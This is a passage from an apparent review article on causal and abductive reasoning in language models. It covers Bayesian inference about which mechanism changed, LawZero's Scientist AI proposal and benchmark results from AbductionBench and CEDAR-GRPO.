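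Maasch and colleagues proved that the rule also holds in more complicated graphs, as long as all the influence passes through certain bottleneck variables. We can therefore test whether a model's answers are valid, meaning close to the truth, and whether they are consistent, meaning that different routes to the same quantity agree.

The test was a word problem about a party where each guest is happy if they receive enough sweets or if certain other guests are happy. The researchers asked seven models yes-or-no questions about who would be happy, sometimes adding an assumption, such as the first guest being happy regardless. From the answers, they calculated 1,000 estimates of each probability for each model. They counted a model as valid for a given probability if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the true value.

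Only o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, was both valid and consistent. None of the other six models produced any estimate of the first guest's effect on the last that was within the limit.

The researchers gave GPT-4o two worked examples in its prompt. When they multiplied its answers about separate stretches of the graph, over 95% of the resulting estimates were accurate on average. But GPT-4o still failed when they asked about the whole graph at once. It sometimes left out a cause, drew a conclusion that did not follow or stopped partway along the chain. Its average error was more than ten times larger with six intermediate variables than with three.

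Maasch and colleagues used only one word problem and intended the experiment as a demonstration, not a thorough comparison of models. The models they tested are also old now. In the more recent CausalDS tests, every model recovered the causal graph from a short story almost perfectly, so a small graph like this one is probably no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest models.

### What scale and further training have changed

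Larger models and more data help with new combinations. He and colleagues cite work showing that scale can produce compositional generalisation if the training data cover enough combinations, and other work showing that coverage alone is not always enough. Reasoning in steps also helps, because each step can be a familiar operation. The success of o1 on the party problem is consistent with this. The failures on SCAN are therefore weak evidence about how current models perform.

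Some of the remaining difficulty concerns the length of the reasoning. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) distinguish between new combinations, longer inputs, and problems that need more complex solutions. A long string of the same letter may be easy to process, while a short logic puzzle may take many steps. They argue that more data cannot entirely remove the difficulty of complex solutions, since there is always a harder problem than any in the training set. The results of He and colleagues fit this argument, because even the model trained on composed tasks became much less accurate as the branching trees grew.

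Interactions are a separate problem that neither scale nor practice at combining operations solves. A model could add the effects of topic and newspaper perfectly and still expect 20 lines about fever from the Herald. Unless some other text mentions the lawsuit, the first sign of it will be an article of only 12 lines. The model would then have to work out whether the Herald treats fevers differently, has started shortening all its articles, or had little space that day.

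## Abduction as a way to work out what has changed

When a model predicts 20 lines about fever from the Herald but there are only 12, it has to generate possible explanations, such as a lawsuit, a new house style or a crowded page, and then estimate which is most likely.

Philosophers have used the word "abduction" for both forming an explanatory hypothesis and choosing one. Peirce described it each way in different places, as Salimi and colleagues recount. Most scholars think he mainly meant forming hypotheses. Inference to the best explanation emphasizes choosing. Gilbert Harman, who introduced it in 1965, held that the choice depends on such things as a hypothesis's simplicity, its plausibility and how much it explains. Peter Lipton later combined the two ideas in a process that first produces a short list of plausible candidates and then picks the best. A model can pick the best candidate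 on the list and still be wrong if the list doesn't include the true explanation.

### Explaining a single event

Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has a step that he calls abduction. Such a question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The method starts from a causal model, including its unobserved background factors, and has three steps:

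1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background factors.
2. Action: set the variable in question to its imagined value, as in do(X = x).
3. Prediction: calculate the outcome from the altered model and the updated background factors.

Suppose the town's newspaper reported fever in a week without an outbreak, and we want to know whether it would also have done so if there had been one. In the original outbreak table, the newspaper reports nine out of ten outbreaks and raises a false alarm in one out of ten weeks without an outbreak. One possible explanation is that the editor is short of news in a tenth of weeks and prints a fever story regardless, has no room for one in another tenth, and prints one only if there is an outbreak in the rest. Since the newspaper reported fever without an outbreak, we infer by abduction that the editor was short of news that week.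 We then set the outbreak to 1 and predict that the newspaper would certainly have reported fever. If we knew only that there was an outbreak, the probability of a report would be 0.9.

A different explanation fits the table equally well. Perhaps the printer uses the wrong front page in 10% of weeks, so the newspaper reports fever when there is none and omits it when there is some. In that case, the false alarm means the printer used the wrong page that week, so if there had been an outbreak, the newspaper would certainly have missed it.

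This kind of abduction assumes the mechanisms are known and infers the circumstances of one case. It suits a crowded page, but after a lasting change, a model also has to test whether the mechanisms themselves still hold.

### Which mechanism changed?

Bayes' rule can handle that doubt by treating each possible set of mechanisms as a hypothesis h. For evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

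where the sum covers every hypothesis considered. The prior P(h) is the hypothesis's probability before the evidence, and the posterior P(h | e) is its probability afterwards.

Suppose a region has many towns, each with a newspaper that behaves as in the original table. Fever reports used to appear in half of the towns each week, and now they appear in 18%. Two explanations could account for the drop.

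| Explanation | P(X=1), outbreaks | P(Y=1 given X=1), coverage | P(Y=1), reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks became rarer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| Newspapers report fewer of them | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.18 |

Counting more reports will never separate these explanations, because both give any series of reports the same probability, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. This is an identifiability problem, and solving it requires a different kind of evidence.

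A doctor now visits one town at random and finds an outbreak. The chance of that was 0.1 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second. With equal priors, the probability that newspapers are reporting less becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6

The strength of the evidence depends on how the doctor picks the town. If she had gone to a town because its newspaper reported fever, the chance of finding an outbreak would have been 0.5 under the first explanation and 0.72 under the second, and the posterior probability of the second would have risen only to 0.59. If she had instead picked a town at random and found it healthy, the probability that outbreaks had become rarer would have been 0.64.

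The two explanations make very different forecasts. The next outbreak has a 0.9 chance of appearing in the local newspaper if outbreaks have become rarer and a 0.26 chance if coverage has fallen. Someone who accepts the better explanation outright will expect 0.26. A Bayesian averages the forecasts, weighted by the posterior:

(5/6 × 0.26) + (1/6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.37

Before the doctor's visit, the average was 0.58, and anyone who insisted on a single explanation would have had to choose arbitrarily between 0.26 and 0.9. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) criticises ordinary neural network training for allowing this kind of arbitrary choice. When several explanations fit the data equally well, a network that puts all its belief in one of them scores as well on the usual training objectives as one that spreads its belief among them.

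The paper's prior favours simple theories by making a theory's probability fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe it. If each bit halves the prior probability, an explanation that takes ten more bits than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. Such a prior would tend to favour explanations in which one mechanism changed over those in which several did, much as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis does. It would not help much in choosing between the two explanations of the fever reports, since each changes one number.

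### Dividing a change among mechanisms

If somebody had recorded outbreaks as well as reports, before and after the change, we could compare the mechanisms directly. The remaining question would be how much each one contributed. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, answer it for systems whose causal graph is already known. With P as the old distribution and P̃ as the new one, the KL divergence splits into one term for each mechanism:

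D(P̃ ‖ P) = Σⱼ D( P̃(xⱼ | paⱼ) ‖ P(xⱼ | paⱼ) )

An unchanged mechanism contributes zero. Each term is an average over the new distribution of the mechanism's parents, so a change contributes more when the parent values it affects are common. If the probability that newspapers report an outbreak falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the change contributes 0.26 when outbreaks occur in half of all weeks, but only 0.05 when they occur in a tenth.

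People often want to explain a change in a single quantity instead, such as the frequency of reports. Suppose outbreaks fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and coverage from 0.9 to 0.5, so that reports fall from 0.50 to 0.14. We can replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and see how far the frequency drops at each step, but the size of each drop depends on the order in which we replace them.

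| Order of replacement | Drop due to outbreaks | Drop due to coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks first | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Coverage first | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Budhathoki and colleagues use the average over all orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. A contribution can be negative, for example if newspapers had begun to cover more outbreaks while outbreaks became rarer. In the worst case, each added variable doubles the computation.

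Later work uses the same approach to find out why a machine learning system's behavior has changed. In an example from *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), the users of a service become more active. If people of each age are as active as before, the link from age to activity is intact, and the cause is a change in who the users are. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) points out that without a causal graph, the number of shifts one could define grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With a graph, the only candidates are changes in the graph's mechanisms. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) applies the method to a graph that was itself learned from data, so an incorrect arrow could lead it to identify the wrong mechanism as the one that changed.

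The method assumes that every relevant variable is recorded. A model that reads newspapers may have only reports of outbreaks, and then it has to infer the actual outbreaks and the change together.

### Why the search is hard

A sum over two hypotheses is short, but real problems have far more hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of rain and wet grass. It is fairly easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but finding the probability of rain given wet grass can be hard, because we have to consider every other kind of weather and also things that nobody mentioned, such as a sprinkler. With 20 possible causes that may each be present or absent, we would already have about a million combinations to consider.

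Explanations in ordinary language are more numerous still. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat an explanation as a missing piece of text. Let X be "The cat was hungry" and Y be "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A good explanation Z is "She ate a mouse". According to the language model, the probability of an explanation is

p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

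where the sum covers every possible Z′. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different explanations of 20 tokens. It can easily calculate p(XZY) for any one of them. Writing a good Z is harder, because a standard model works from left to right and has to choose each word of the explanation before it reaches the ending.

One established solution, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from some explanation and makes a long series of small random changes, keeping those that improve the fit and some that do not. It can be very slow, tends to get stuck near one type of explanation, and has to start again for each new question. Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance by training a network to propose explanations directly. The same network is then used for many questions, which spreads the computation spent on training across all of them.

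### Training a network to propose explanations

Hu and colleagues did this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. They trained a model q to propose each explanation Z with a probability proportional to a reward, here R(Z) = p(XZY). If one explanation has five times the reward of another, the model should propose it five times as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the model towards proposing only the better one.

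Training can achieve this without calculating the enormous sum. Consider an explanation that stops after i tokens and a longer version that stops after j. In a perfectly trained model,

q(stop at i) / q(stop at j) = R(first i tokens) / R(first j tokens)

where q(stop at i) is the probability of writing exactly the first i tokens and then stopping. The loss is the square of the difference between the logarithms of the two sides, added up over all pairs i and j. The posterior probability of any explanation is its reward divided by the same sum, so the sum drops out when we divide one probability by another.

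The test closest to abduction used five-sentence stories. The model received the first three sentences and the last, and had to write the fourth. GPT-4's grades averaged 3.4 after GFlowNet training, 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for a model that was only prompted. An automatic measure of similarity to the story's actual fourth sentence gave the same ranking.

In another test, the model had to decide whether a sentence from a film review stated a fact or an opinion. It wrote a reason first and then an answer.

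| Labelled examples | Supervised fine-tuning | GFlowNet training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.3% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 87.7% |

The advantage appeared when examples were scarce but had disappeared by 50 examples. Goyal and Bengio expected this pattern from built-in assumptions in general. On arithmetic, a model trained on problems with three or four numbers correctly solved 40.7% of problems with five, compared with 12.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

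These experiments are dated, since the largest model had 6 billion parameters and today's leading models routinely write out long chains of reasoning. One limitation would apply to a model of any size, though. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the method improves the search for explanations but not the knowledge in the language model, which still sets the reward. If the model learned from years when newspapers covered nearly every outbreak, it may give "the newspapers have cut their coverage" a low reward, and the trained network will then rarely propose it.

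### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a system built around explanation. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents it mainly as a route to safer AI, but it is also a detailed plan for a model that infers hidden causes from text.

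The plan begins with a step called contextualisation, which sorts every record in the training data into one of two kinds. Measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time. For example, "There is fever in the town" would become "The Courier wrote on 3 May that there was fever in the town", which is true even if the Courier was wrong.

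The system treats the truth of a claim as a latent variable. Whenever a source asserts something, the system must consider "this claim is true" as one possible cause of the assertion, alongside others such as an editor's need for more news. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that this forces the model to judge, for each piece of text, whether what the person said was true.

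Two trained components then work together. The Predictor receives a statement y and some context x, and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the set of n training records. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.05. The Explainer performs amortised inference. It proposes a few latent statements that bear on the question, the Predictor samples whether each is true, and the system averages its answers over many such samples.

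For the fever reports, the Explainer might propose "newspapers now report fewer outbreaks". If the Predictor gave this a probability of 5/6 after the doctor's visit, it would be true in about five of every six samples, and the forecasts for the next outbreak would average 0.37. The Explainer generates hypotheses and the Predictor weighs them, as in Lipton's two stages, except that the system never has to accept one.

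Separating claims from facts is especially appealing when the world changes. Replaying old text can preserve facts that have since become false, but a dated record of what someone wrote stays true. A model trained on such records could keep last year's articles and still infer that the president they name is no longer in office.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which sets out an earlier version of the plan, adds an argument about how much data is needed. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large network. A system that knew the rules could generate as many practice games as needed. Similarly, a compact causal theory could generate simulated examples to train a network that answers questions. After a change in the world, new data would be needed only to correct the theory, though the network would still have to train on new simulations. In Go, however,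 the programmers already knew the rules, and the paper acknowledges that such methods have generally done less well when a system has to learn them.

### What the paper proves and what it assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove two fairly modest results about the Predictor's accuracy. The first is that, with enough training, the Predictor will very rarely give a statement a high probability when the exact posterior does not. For example, cases where it gives more than 95% and the posterior gives less than 90% become vanishingly rare. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask. The second is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor's classifications of observable statements as true, false or unknown approach those of the ideal posterior, provided one could deduce the statements' truth from the data.

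Both results measure the Predictor against the posterior, which can be wrong. If the records contained only fever reports, a perfect Predictor would stay at 50% on whether outbreaks had become rarer. That answer would be correct and useful, but it would not settle the question.

The wider case for the Predictor's accuracy depends on further assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires in the fever example |
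|---|---|
| At least one of the causal models considered is correct | The true reason for the fall in reports is among the candidates |
| The data eventually reveal as much about causes as all observable facts could | The records include evidence about outbreaks as well as reports |
| Every mechanism at work in the future also worked in the past | A new editor follows a rule that already governed earlier editors |
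| The Predictor understands latent statements as intended | "There is an outbreak" refers to sick people and not to talk of sickness |

Whether the third assumption rules out the changes that cause trouble depends on how one describes them. If the model contains only outbreaks and reports, a stricter editor changes the mechanism that links them. If it also contains the editor's policy, the rule that links outbreaks and policy to reports can stay the same while the policy changes, and the policy becomes one more latent variable to infer. This works well for physics, which the paper gives as its example, and for editors who resemble past editors. It is harder to see what past mechanism would cover a new kind of institution, unless the model describes the world at the level of individual people or below.

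Bengio and colleagues argue informally for the fourth assumption. A latent statement has to fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements and many people's claims at once, so a hidden second meaning should fit the data less well. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this assumption and said he could not completely rule out a drift in meaning.

Much of the system does not exist yet. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It reports no experiments, and it leaves efficient approximation of the posterior and tests of the assumptions about language to future work. The earlier plan noted that researchers had tried comparable methods only on specialised problems, with theories short enough for a much smaller network than leading AI systems use.

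The design also does not learn continuously. Each training run uses a fixed set of records, and later observations go into a larger set for the next run. Between runs, the system can take new documents as context once it has sorted their contents into facts and claims. This approach avoids overwriting old knowledge, but the system has to be retrained from time to time.

### Can a system learn causes without acting?

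Bengio describes the system as a theoretical scientist who studies data and plans no experiments. One objection is that observation alone cannot separate the possible causes of a correlation, so a system that never acts could be perfectly trained and still fail to identify what causes what.

The premise holds for learning without causal assumptions, but this system would have several. The paper's causal models do not allow a cause to come later than its effect. The records would also contain many causal claims, and most people use words like "because" correctly most of the time. In addition, the records would include the results of other people's experiments. Lampinen and colleagues trained passive learners that acquired causal strategies from records of this kind, although the researchers caution that confounding remains a challenge for such learners.

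A critic could object that a system which relies on other people's causal claims is good at indexing existing knowledge but poor at discovering new causes. The objection is strongest for recent changes, because people may not have written down the explanation yet. The 2026 paper replies that the wider system may act even though the Predictor does not. Ordinary software or human researchers can run searches and experiments under explicit rules, and the results enter as new records. But the design forbids training the Predictor on the effects of its own answers.

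The doctor in the fever example could rely on observation alone, because the direction of causation was never in doubt. The doctor can also use the posterior to choose the most informative observation. If the explanations start out equally probable, visiting a random town provides 0.15 bits of information on average about which is right, while checking whether the newspaper covered an outbreak the doctor already knows about provides 0.33 bits. But finding out whether fever stories themselves made people report sick might require someone to withhold a few stories. A predictor that can only request experiments would then depend on people who are willing and able to run them.

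### When the true explanation is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses being considered. Suppose both mechanisms changed, so that outbreaks fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and coverage from 0.9 to 0.37. Reports again fall to 0.18. A model that considers only the two original explanations then receives the results of visits to 100 randomly chosen towns, 30 of which have an outbreak.

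Neither explanation fits, since one predicts about 10 outbreaks and the other about 50. But the data are roughly 1,260 times more likely under the second, so with equal priors the model gives it a posterior probability of 99.9%. Under that explanation, outbreaks are as common as ever, but they have actually fallen by two fifths, and more visits would raise its probability further.

Bengio and colleagues rule out this failure by assuming that a correct causal model is available. They justify the assumption by noting that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express any known scientific theory. The right explanation is therefore probably somewhere in the search space, but the Explainer proposes only a few statements at a time. The earlier plan compares the search to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter,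 who can't be sure of finding them all without trying every spot. Its partial remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. This would help more with chemistry than with an unexplained change in last month's news.

Reserving some probability for "something else" does not solve the problem either, because that hypothesis makes no definite prediction to compare with the evidence. A model can, however, check whether its best explanation fits the evidence well in absolute terms. If half of all towns had outbreaks, the chance of finding outbreaks in 30 or fewer of 100 towns would be about 1 in 25,000. A result like that is a strong reason to look for another explanation, which the model then has to come up with.

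## How well language models reason abductively

Noticing that an explanation fits badly is useful only if a model can then find a better one. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by running eight language models on 27 existing datasets, which range from two-sentence stories to medical diagnosis and cloud computing failures. The model selects an explanation from a list in some tasks and generates one in others. It receives all the evidence at the start in 21 datasets, has to ask for evidence in five, and receives it in a fixed sequence in one.

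The eight models, most of them small or fast, are GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and six from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families. The largest of those six has 31 billion parameters. The benchmark does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which CausalDS tested. It also uses only 50 cases from each dataset, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if each case runs once.

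### Selecting and generating explanations

Models did much better at choosing an explanation from a list than at generating one. On e-CARE, a test of everyday causes, average accuracy fell from 82.8% for choosing to 47.5% for generating. The drop was even larger on ART, where the task is to explain what happened between two events. But GPT-5.4 showed no such drop on ART in the survey of abduction by Salimi and colleagues, which has the same lead author.

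| Test | Who took it | Selecting | Generating | What counted as success when generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART (short stories) | AbductionBench, average | 84.5% | 38.2% | The same explanation as the reference |
| ART (short stories) | Survey, GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 94.0% | Any valid explanation |
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | Survey, GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% | A correct disease among three guesses |

The two ART results differ mainly because the answers were marked differently. In one ART story, a woman has a public holiday, and she and her husband then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The two options are that they went cycling by a lake and that they had no time to do anything. Cycling is the better choice, but a model asked for its own explanation might reasonably suggest a day of gardening. AbductionBench would mark this answer wrong because it names a different cause, whereas the survey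 accepted any explanation that connected the two events.

DDXPlus gives clearer evidence of a gap, because the survey used the same measure for both versions: whether the model's top three answers included a correct disease. GPT-5.4 almost always succeeded when given a list of candidate diseases, but failed in more than a third of cases without one. A model trying to work out why fever reports have fallen also lacks a list that is sure to contain the true reason.

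In AbductionBench, accuracy at selecting explanations fell by an average of 10.6 points when more than one option could be correct, and by 27.7 points for the smallest Qwen model. Models seem to find it harder to judge each explanation separately than to pick the best one.

Choosing between explanations of a short text may not require much reasoning. In AbductionBench, Jev, a commercial system that picks an option without generating text, scored 88.0% on e-CARE, and few of the language models beat it. On True Detective, a collection of long mystery stories, Jev scored 36.0%, compared with 73.3% for a language model. Scores on these mysteries have risen quickly. The best model in the survey solved 42.9%, slightly below the human average of 47%. However, the two studies used different prompts, and AbductionBench used only 50 of the stories.

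### Abduction compared with deduction and induction

The survey also pooled results from three 2025 studies that tested models on several kinds of reasoning. Median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. Models that did well on deduction often did much worse on abduction. The comparison is rough because each median depends on how hard the datasets were, and few experiments tested the same model in the same way on all three kinds of reasoning.

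In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared abduction with deduction more closely, building 216 problems of each kind from the same sentences. The abductive problems follow the pattern of Peirce's beans. In half of them, the right answer was that neither hypothesis offered was a good explanation. For example, if everything white came from the bag and these balls are white, it follows that they came from the bag, but that does not explain why they are white.

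GPT-4 scored 41.7% on abduction and 72.2% on deduction. Eight worked examples raised its deduction score to 95.8% but lowered its abduction score to 28.7%. Without the examples, it never answered "neither" on the 108 abductive problems where that was correct, so always answering "neither" would have scored higher. Its answers to the abductive problems matched the deductive answer key more often (51.9%) than they matched the abductive key, which suggests it partly treated them as deduction. Llama-3-70B did much better with examples, scoring 75.5% on abduction and 84.7% on deduction.

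Abe and colleagues also found a belief bias, in which a model reasons less accurately when a premise contradicts common sense. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 47.0% of the abductive problems whose rule agreed with common sense and 34.9% of those whose rule contradicted it. The other three models showed the same pattern. This bias would be especially harmful after the world changes, when a true new rule may contradict almost everything the model has read.

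These results are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the ten-token limit on each answer left no room for written reasoning. The difficulty with "neither" has lasted longer. Much newer models in CausalDS still had trouble recognising questions with no answer.

### When written reasoning helps

AbductionBench ran its single-turn tasks twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking the model to write out its reasoning first. Averaged over the datasets, writing out the reasoning improved the performance of four of the eight models and made little difference to the others. Some individual datasets showed large gains, though, and others large losses.

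| Task | Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the missing fact in a logical argument (NeuLR) | Qwen-3.5-4B | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| Find the missing fact in a set of rules (ProofWriter) | Gemma-4-E2B | 15.3% | 52.7% |
| Propose a mechanism in materials science | GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| Explain an unlikely outcome (UNcommonsense) | Qwen-3.5-2B | 34.7% | 18.7% |
| Propose a hypothesis under logical constraints (UniADILR-HGc) | Gemma-4-E4B | 40.0% | 2.7% |

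The researchers conclude that written reasoning helps when the explanation follows from a chain of premises and often hurts when the model has to propose one more freely. The result in the last row doesn't fit this conclusion well, since that task is also formal and has a single answer that a program can check. The Qwen figures are less reliable than the rest because these models, especially the small ones, often failed to follow the instructions for written reasoning, and the scores cover only the runs they completed.

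Models were generally less accurate when they used more reasoning steps. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it used two steps and 53.1% when it used eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. The extra steps did not necessarily cause the errors, because a hard problem is likely to produce both a long chain and a wrong answer. The pattern held for short, medium and long inputs, but grouping inputs by length does not control for difficulty, which can vary greatly among inputs of the same length. The shortest chains were not always the most accurate. Gemma-4-31B scored 18.4% with one step and 78.6% with six.

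The content of a reasoning chain may be a better sign of whether it is correct than its length. In three of the larger models, correct chains used 72% of the evidence on average and incorrect ones 61%. Correct chains also compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. In all eight models, incorrect chains contained more unresolved contradictions from the first few steps. Correct and incorrect chains barely differed in whether they argued from the evidence to the explanation or the other way round, with average scores of 0.70 and 0.69.

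### Asking for evidence

In the fever example, a doctor's visit could show whether outbreaks or coverage had fallen, but somebody had to think of sending the doctor. Four of AbductionBench's five interactive datasets test a similar skill by having the model question a simulated patient or examiner before making a diagnosis. In the fifth, the model investigates a fault in a cloud computing system.

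Scores were low. The best model solved 58% of the cases in one medical dataset but only 10% of the cloud faults, and four of the eight models solved no cloud faults. The models' questions also became less relevant in later steps. A language-model judge considered 52% of Gemini-3.8-Flash's questions relevant to the true answer at the first step, but only 25% at the last. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the share fell from 37% to 18%. Part of this decline occurs because easy cases end early, leaving only the hard ones in the later steps.

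Investigations that opened with a relevant question or action were more than twice as likely to end with the right answer as the rest (39.7% compared with 16.6%), but only 35% opened that way. A relevant opening may help a model find the answer, or it may show that the model already has a good idea of what is wrong.

### Revising a hypothesis as evidence arrives

One dataset tests whether a model revises its answer as evidence accumulates, which is the closest AbductionBench comes to testing adaptation in a changing world. The task is to name the group responsible for a series of cyberattacks. The researchers took 57 cases, involving 39 groups, from an existing benchmark called AthenaBench and divided the evidence in each into four to six turns. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, including the group's profile and motives, the techniques it uses and its known attacks. After each turn,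 the model names one group. It still has all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers.

Each model worked through 50 of the cases, making 400 runs in total. In 78.5% of the runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Between the first and last turns, accuracy rose from 40% to 44% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6-Luna, and did not change for the other six models. The first-turn scores imply that 326 runs began with the wrong group, so the models corrected about 2% of their initial mistakes.

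Sticking with a first answer is reasonable if the early evidence is decisive, but here the first answer was usually wrong. Suppose the first turn makes a wrong group three times as probable as the right one, and each later turn favours the right group by two to one. After two more turns, the right group leads by four to three, and a Bayesian would switch. Changing answers more often is not enough, though, since Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never reached the right group.

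The researchers interpret the result as anchoring, in which a model holds on to its first explanation. That is plausible, particularly since each model could see its earlier answers and may have tried to stay consistent with them. But some errors may come from missing knowledge, since a model that knows little about a hacking group cannot identify it however much evidence it receives. AbductionBench never gives a model all the evidence for a case at once, so its results cannot be used to work out how many errors came from each cause.

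The researchers also put the models at a disadvantage by switching off built-in reasoning in all the multi-turn tasks, except in Gemini-3.8-Flash, where they could only set it to the minimum. Each case ran once per model, so Gemini's gain of four points amounts to two cases. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each answer was right, because many hacking groups have several names. The researchers checked random samples of its judgements but did not systematically measure its error rate.

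Even a perfect score would not show how well a model copes with non-stationary data. In each case the same group is responsible throughout and only the model's information about it changes, so all the evidence remains relevant. When the world changes, some of the older evidence describes conditions that no longer exist, and the model also has to decide what to discount. A model that fails to revise a wrong answer when all the evidence concerns the same fact will probably do worse when some of it is outdated.

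### Can training improve abduction?

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, used reinforcement learning to train four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,400 problems. The problems included choosing the cause of an event and finding a missing fact or a hidden rule. The model wrote four answers to each one, and the reward for an answer was

R = (r_cor + r_cov + r_dir) / 3

Here r_cor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_cov is the share of the observations that the reasoning accounts for. r_dir is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation, and 0.5 if it is mixed. A correct answer scores about 0.89 if its reasoning starts from the evidence and accounts for two of three observations. A wrong answer can still score 0.67 if its reasoning starts from the evidence and accounts for every observation,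 which is twice the score of a correct answer whose reasoning starts from an assumed explanation and accounts for none.

The researchers then tested the models on 11 tasks not used in training, and every model improved on every task. The average gain was 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over models rewarded only for correct answers. For two of the models, they also compared other kinds of training. The table shows the average change from the original model.

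| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked abductive problems | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on general reasoning, correctness only | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on abduction, correctness only | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Correctness and coverage of the evidence | +6.4 | +4.3 |
| Correctness and direction | +6.3 | +3.9 |
| All three | +8.2 | +7.3 |

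The choice of problems mattered most, since using the same method with general reasoning problems made both models slightly worse. Rewarding the direction of reasoning added little unless the reward also covered the evidence. This is consistent with the finding in AbductionBench that direction barely distinguishes correct chains from incorrect ones. The two extra rewards together added several times the sum of their separate effects, which is harder to explain.

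The largest gain, 30.8 points on a set of murder mysteries, calls for some caution. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24.8% to 53.2% on the same mysteries, but the survey had recorded 52.4% for that model without any extra training. So training may mostly have removed a weakness that appeared only with this study's prompts. Practice with the required answer format cannot fully explain the gains, since the models trained on general reasoning used the same format and did not improve on the mysteries.

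Performance also rose on the non-abductive control tasks, such as predicting the effect of an event, so the training seems to have improved reasoning more generally. That broader improvement is useful, but it makes it harder to attribute the gains to abduction in particular.

CEDAR-GRPO shows that practice at abduction can help models with new tasks, which are a kind of distribution shift. It does not test whether the trained models cope better when facts change or forget less during further training. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the training increased how often the model recognised a mistake in its own reasoning and changed direction, from 0.69 times per answer to 1.09. Running the trained models on the AthenaBench sequences would show whether they are also more likely to give up a wrong hypothesis when new evidence arrives. To test the link with continual learning, researchers could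 take copies of a model with and without the abductive training, train both on a stream of text in which some facts become false, and compare how quickly each corrects those facts and how much else it forgets.
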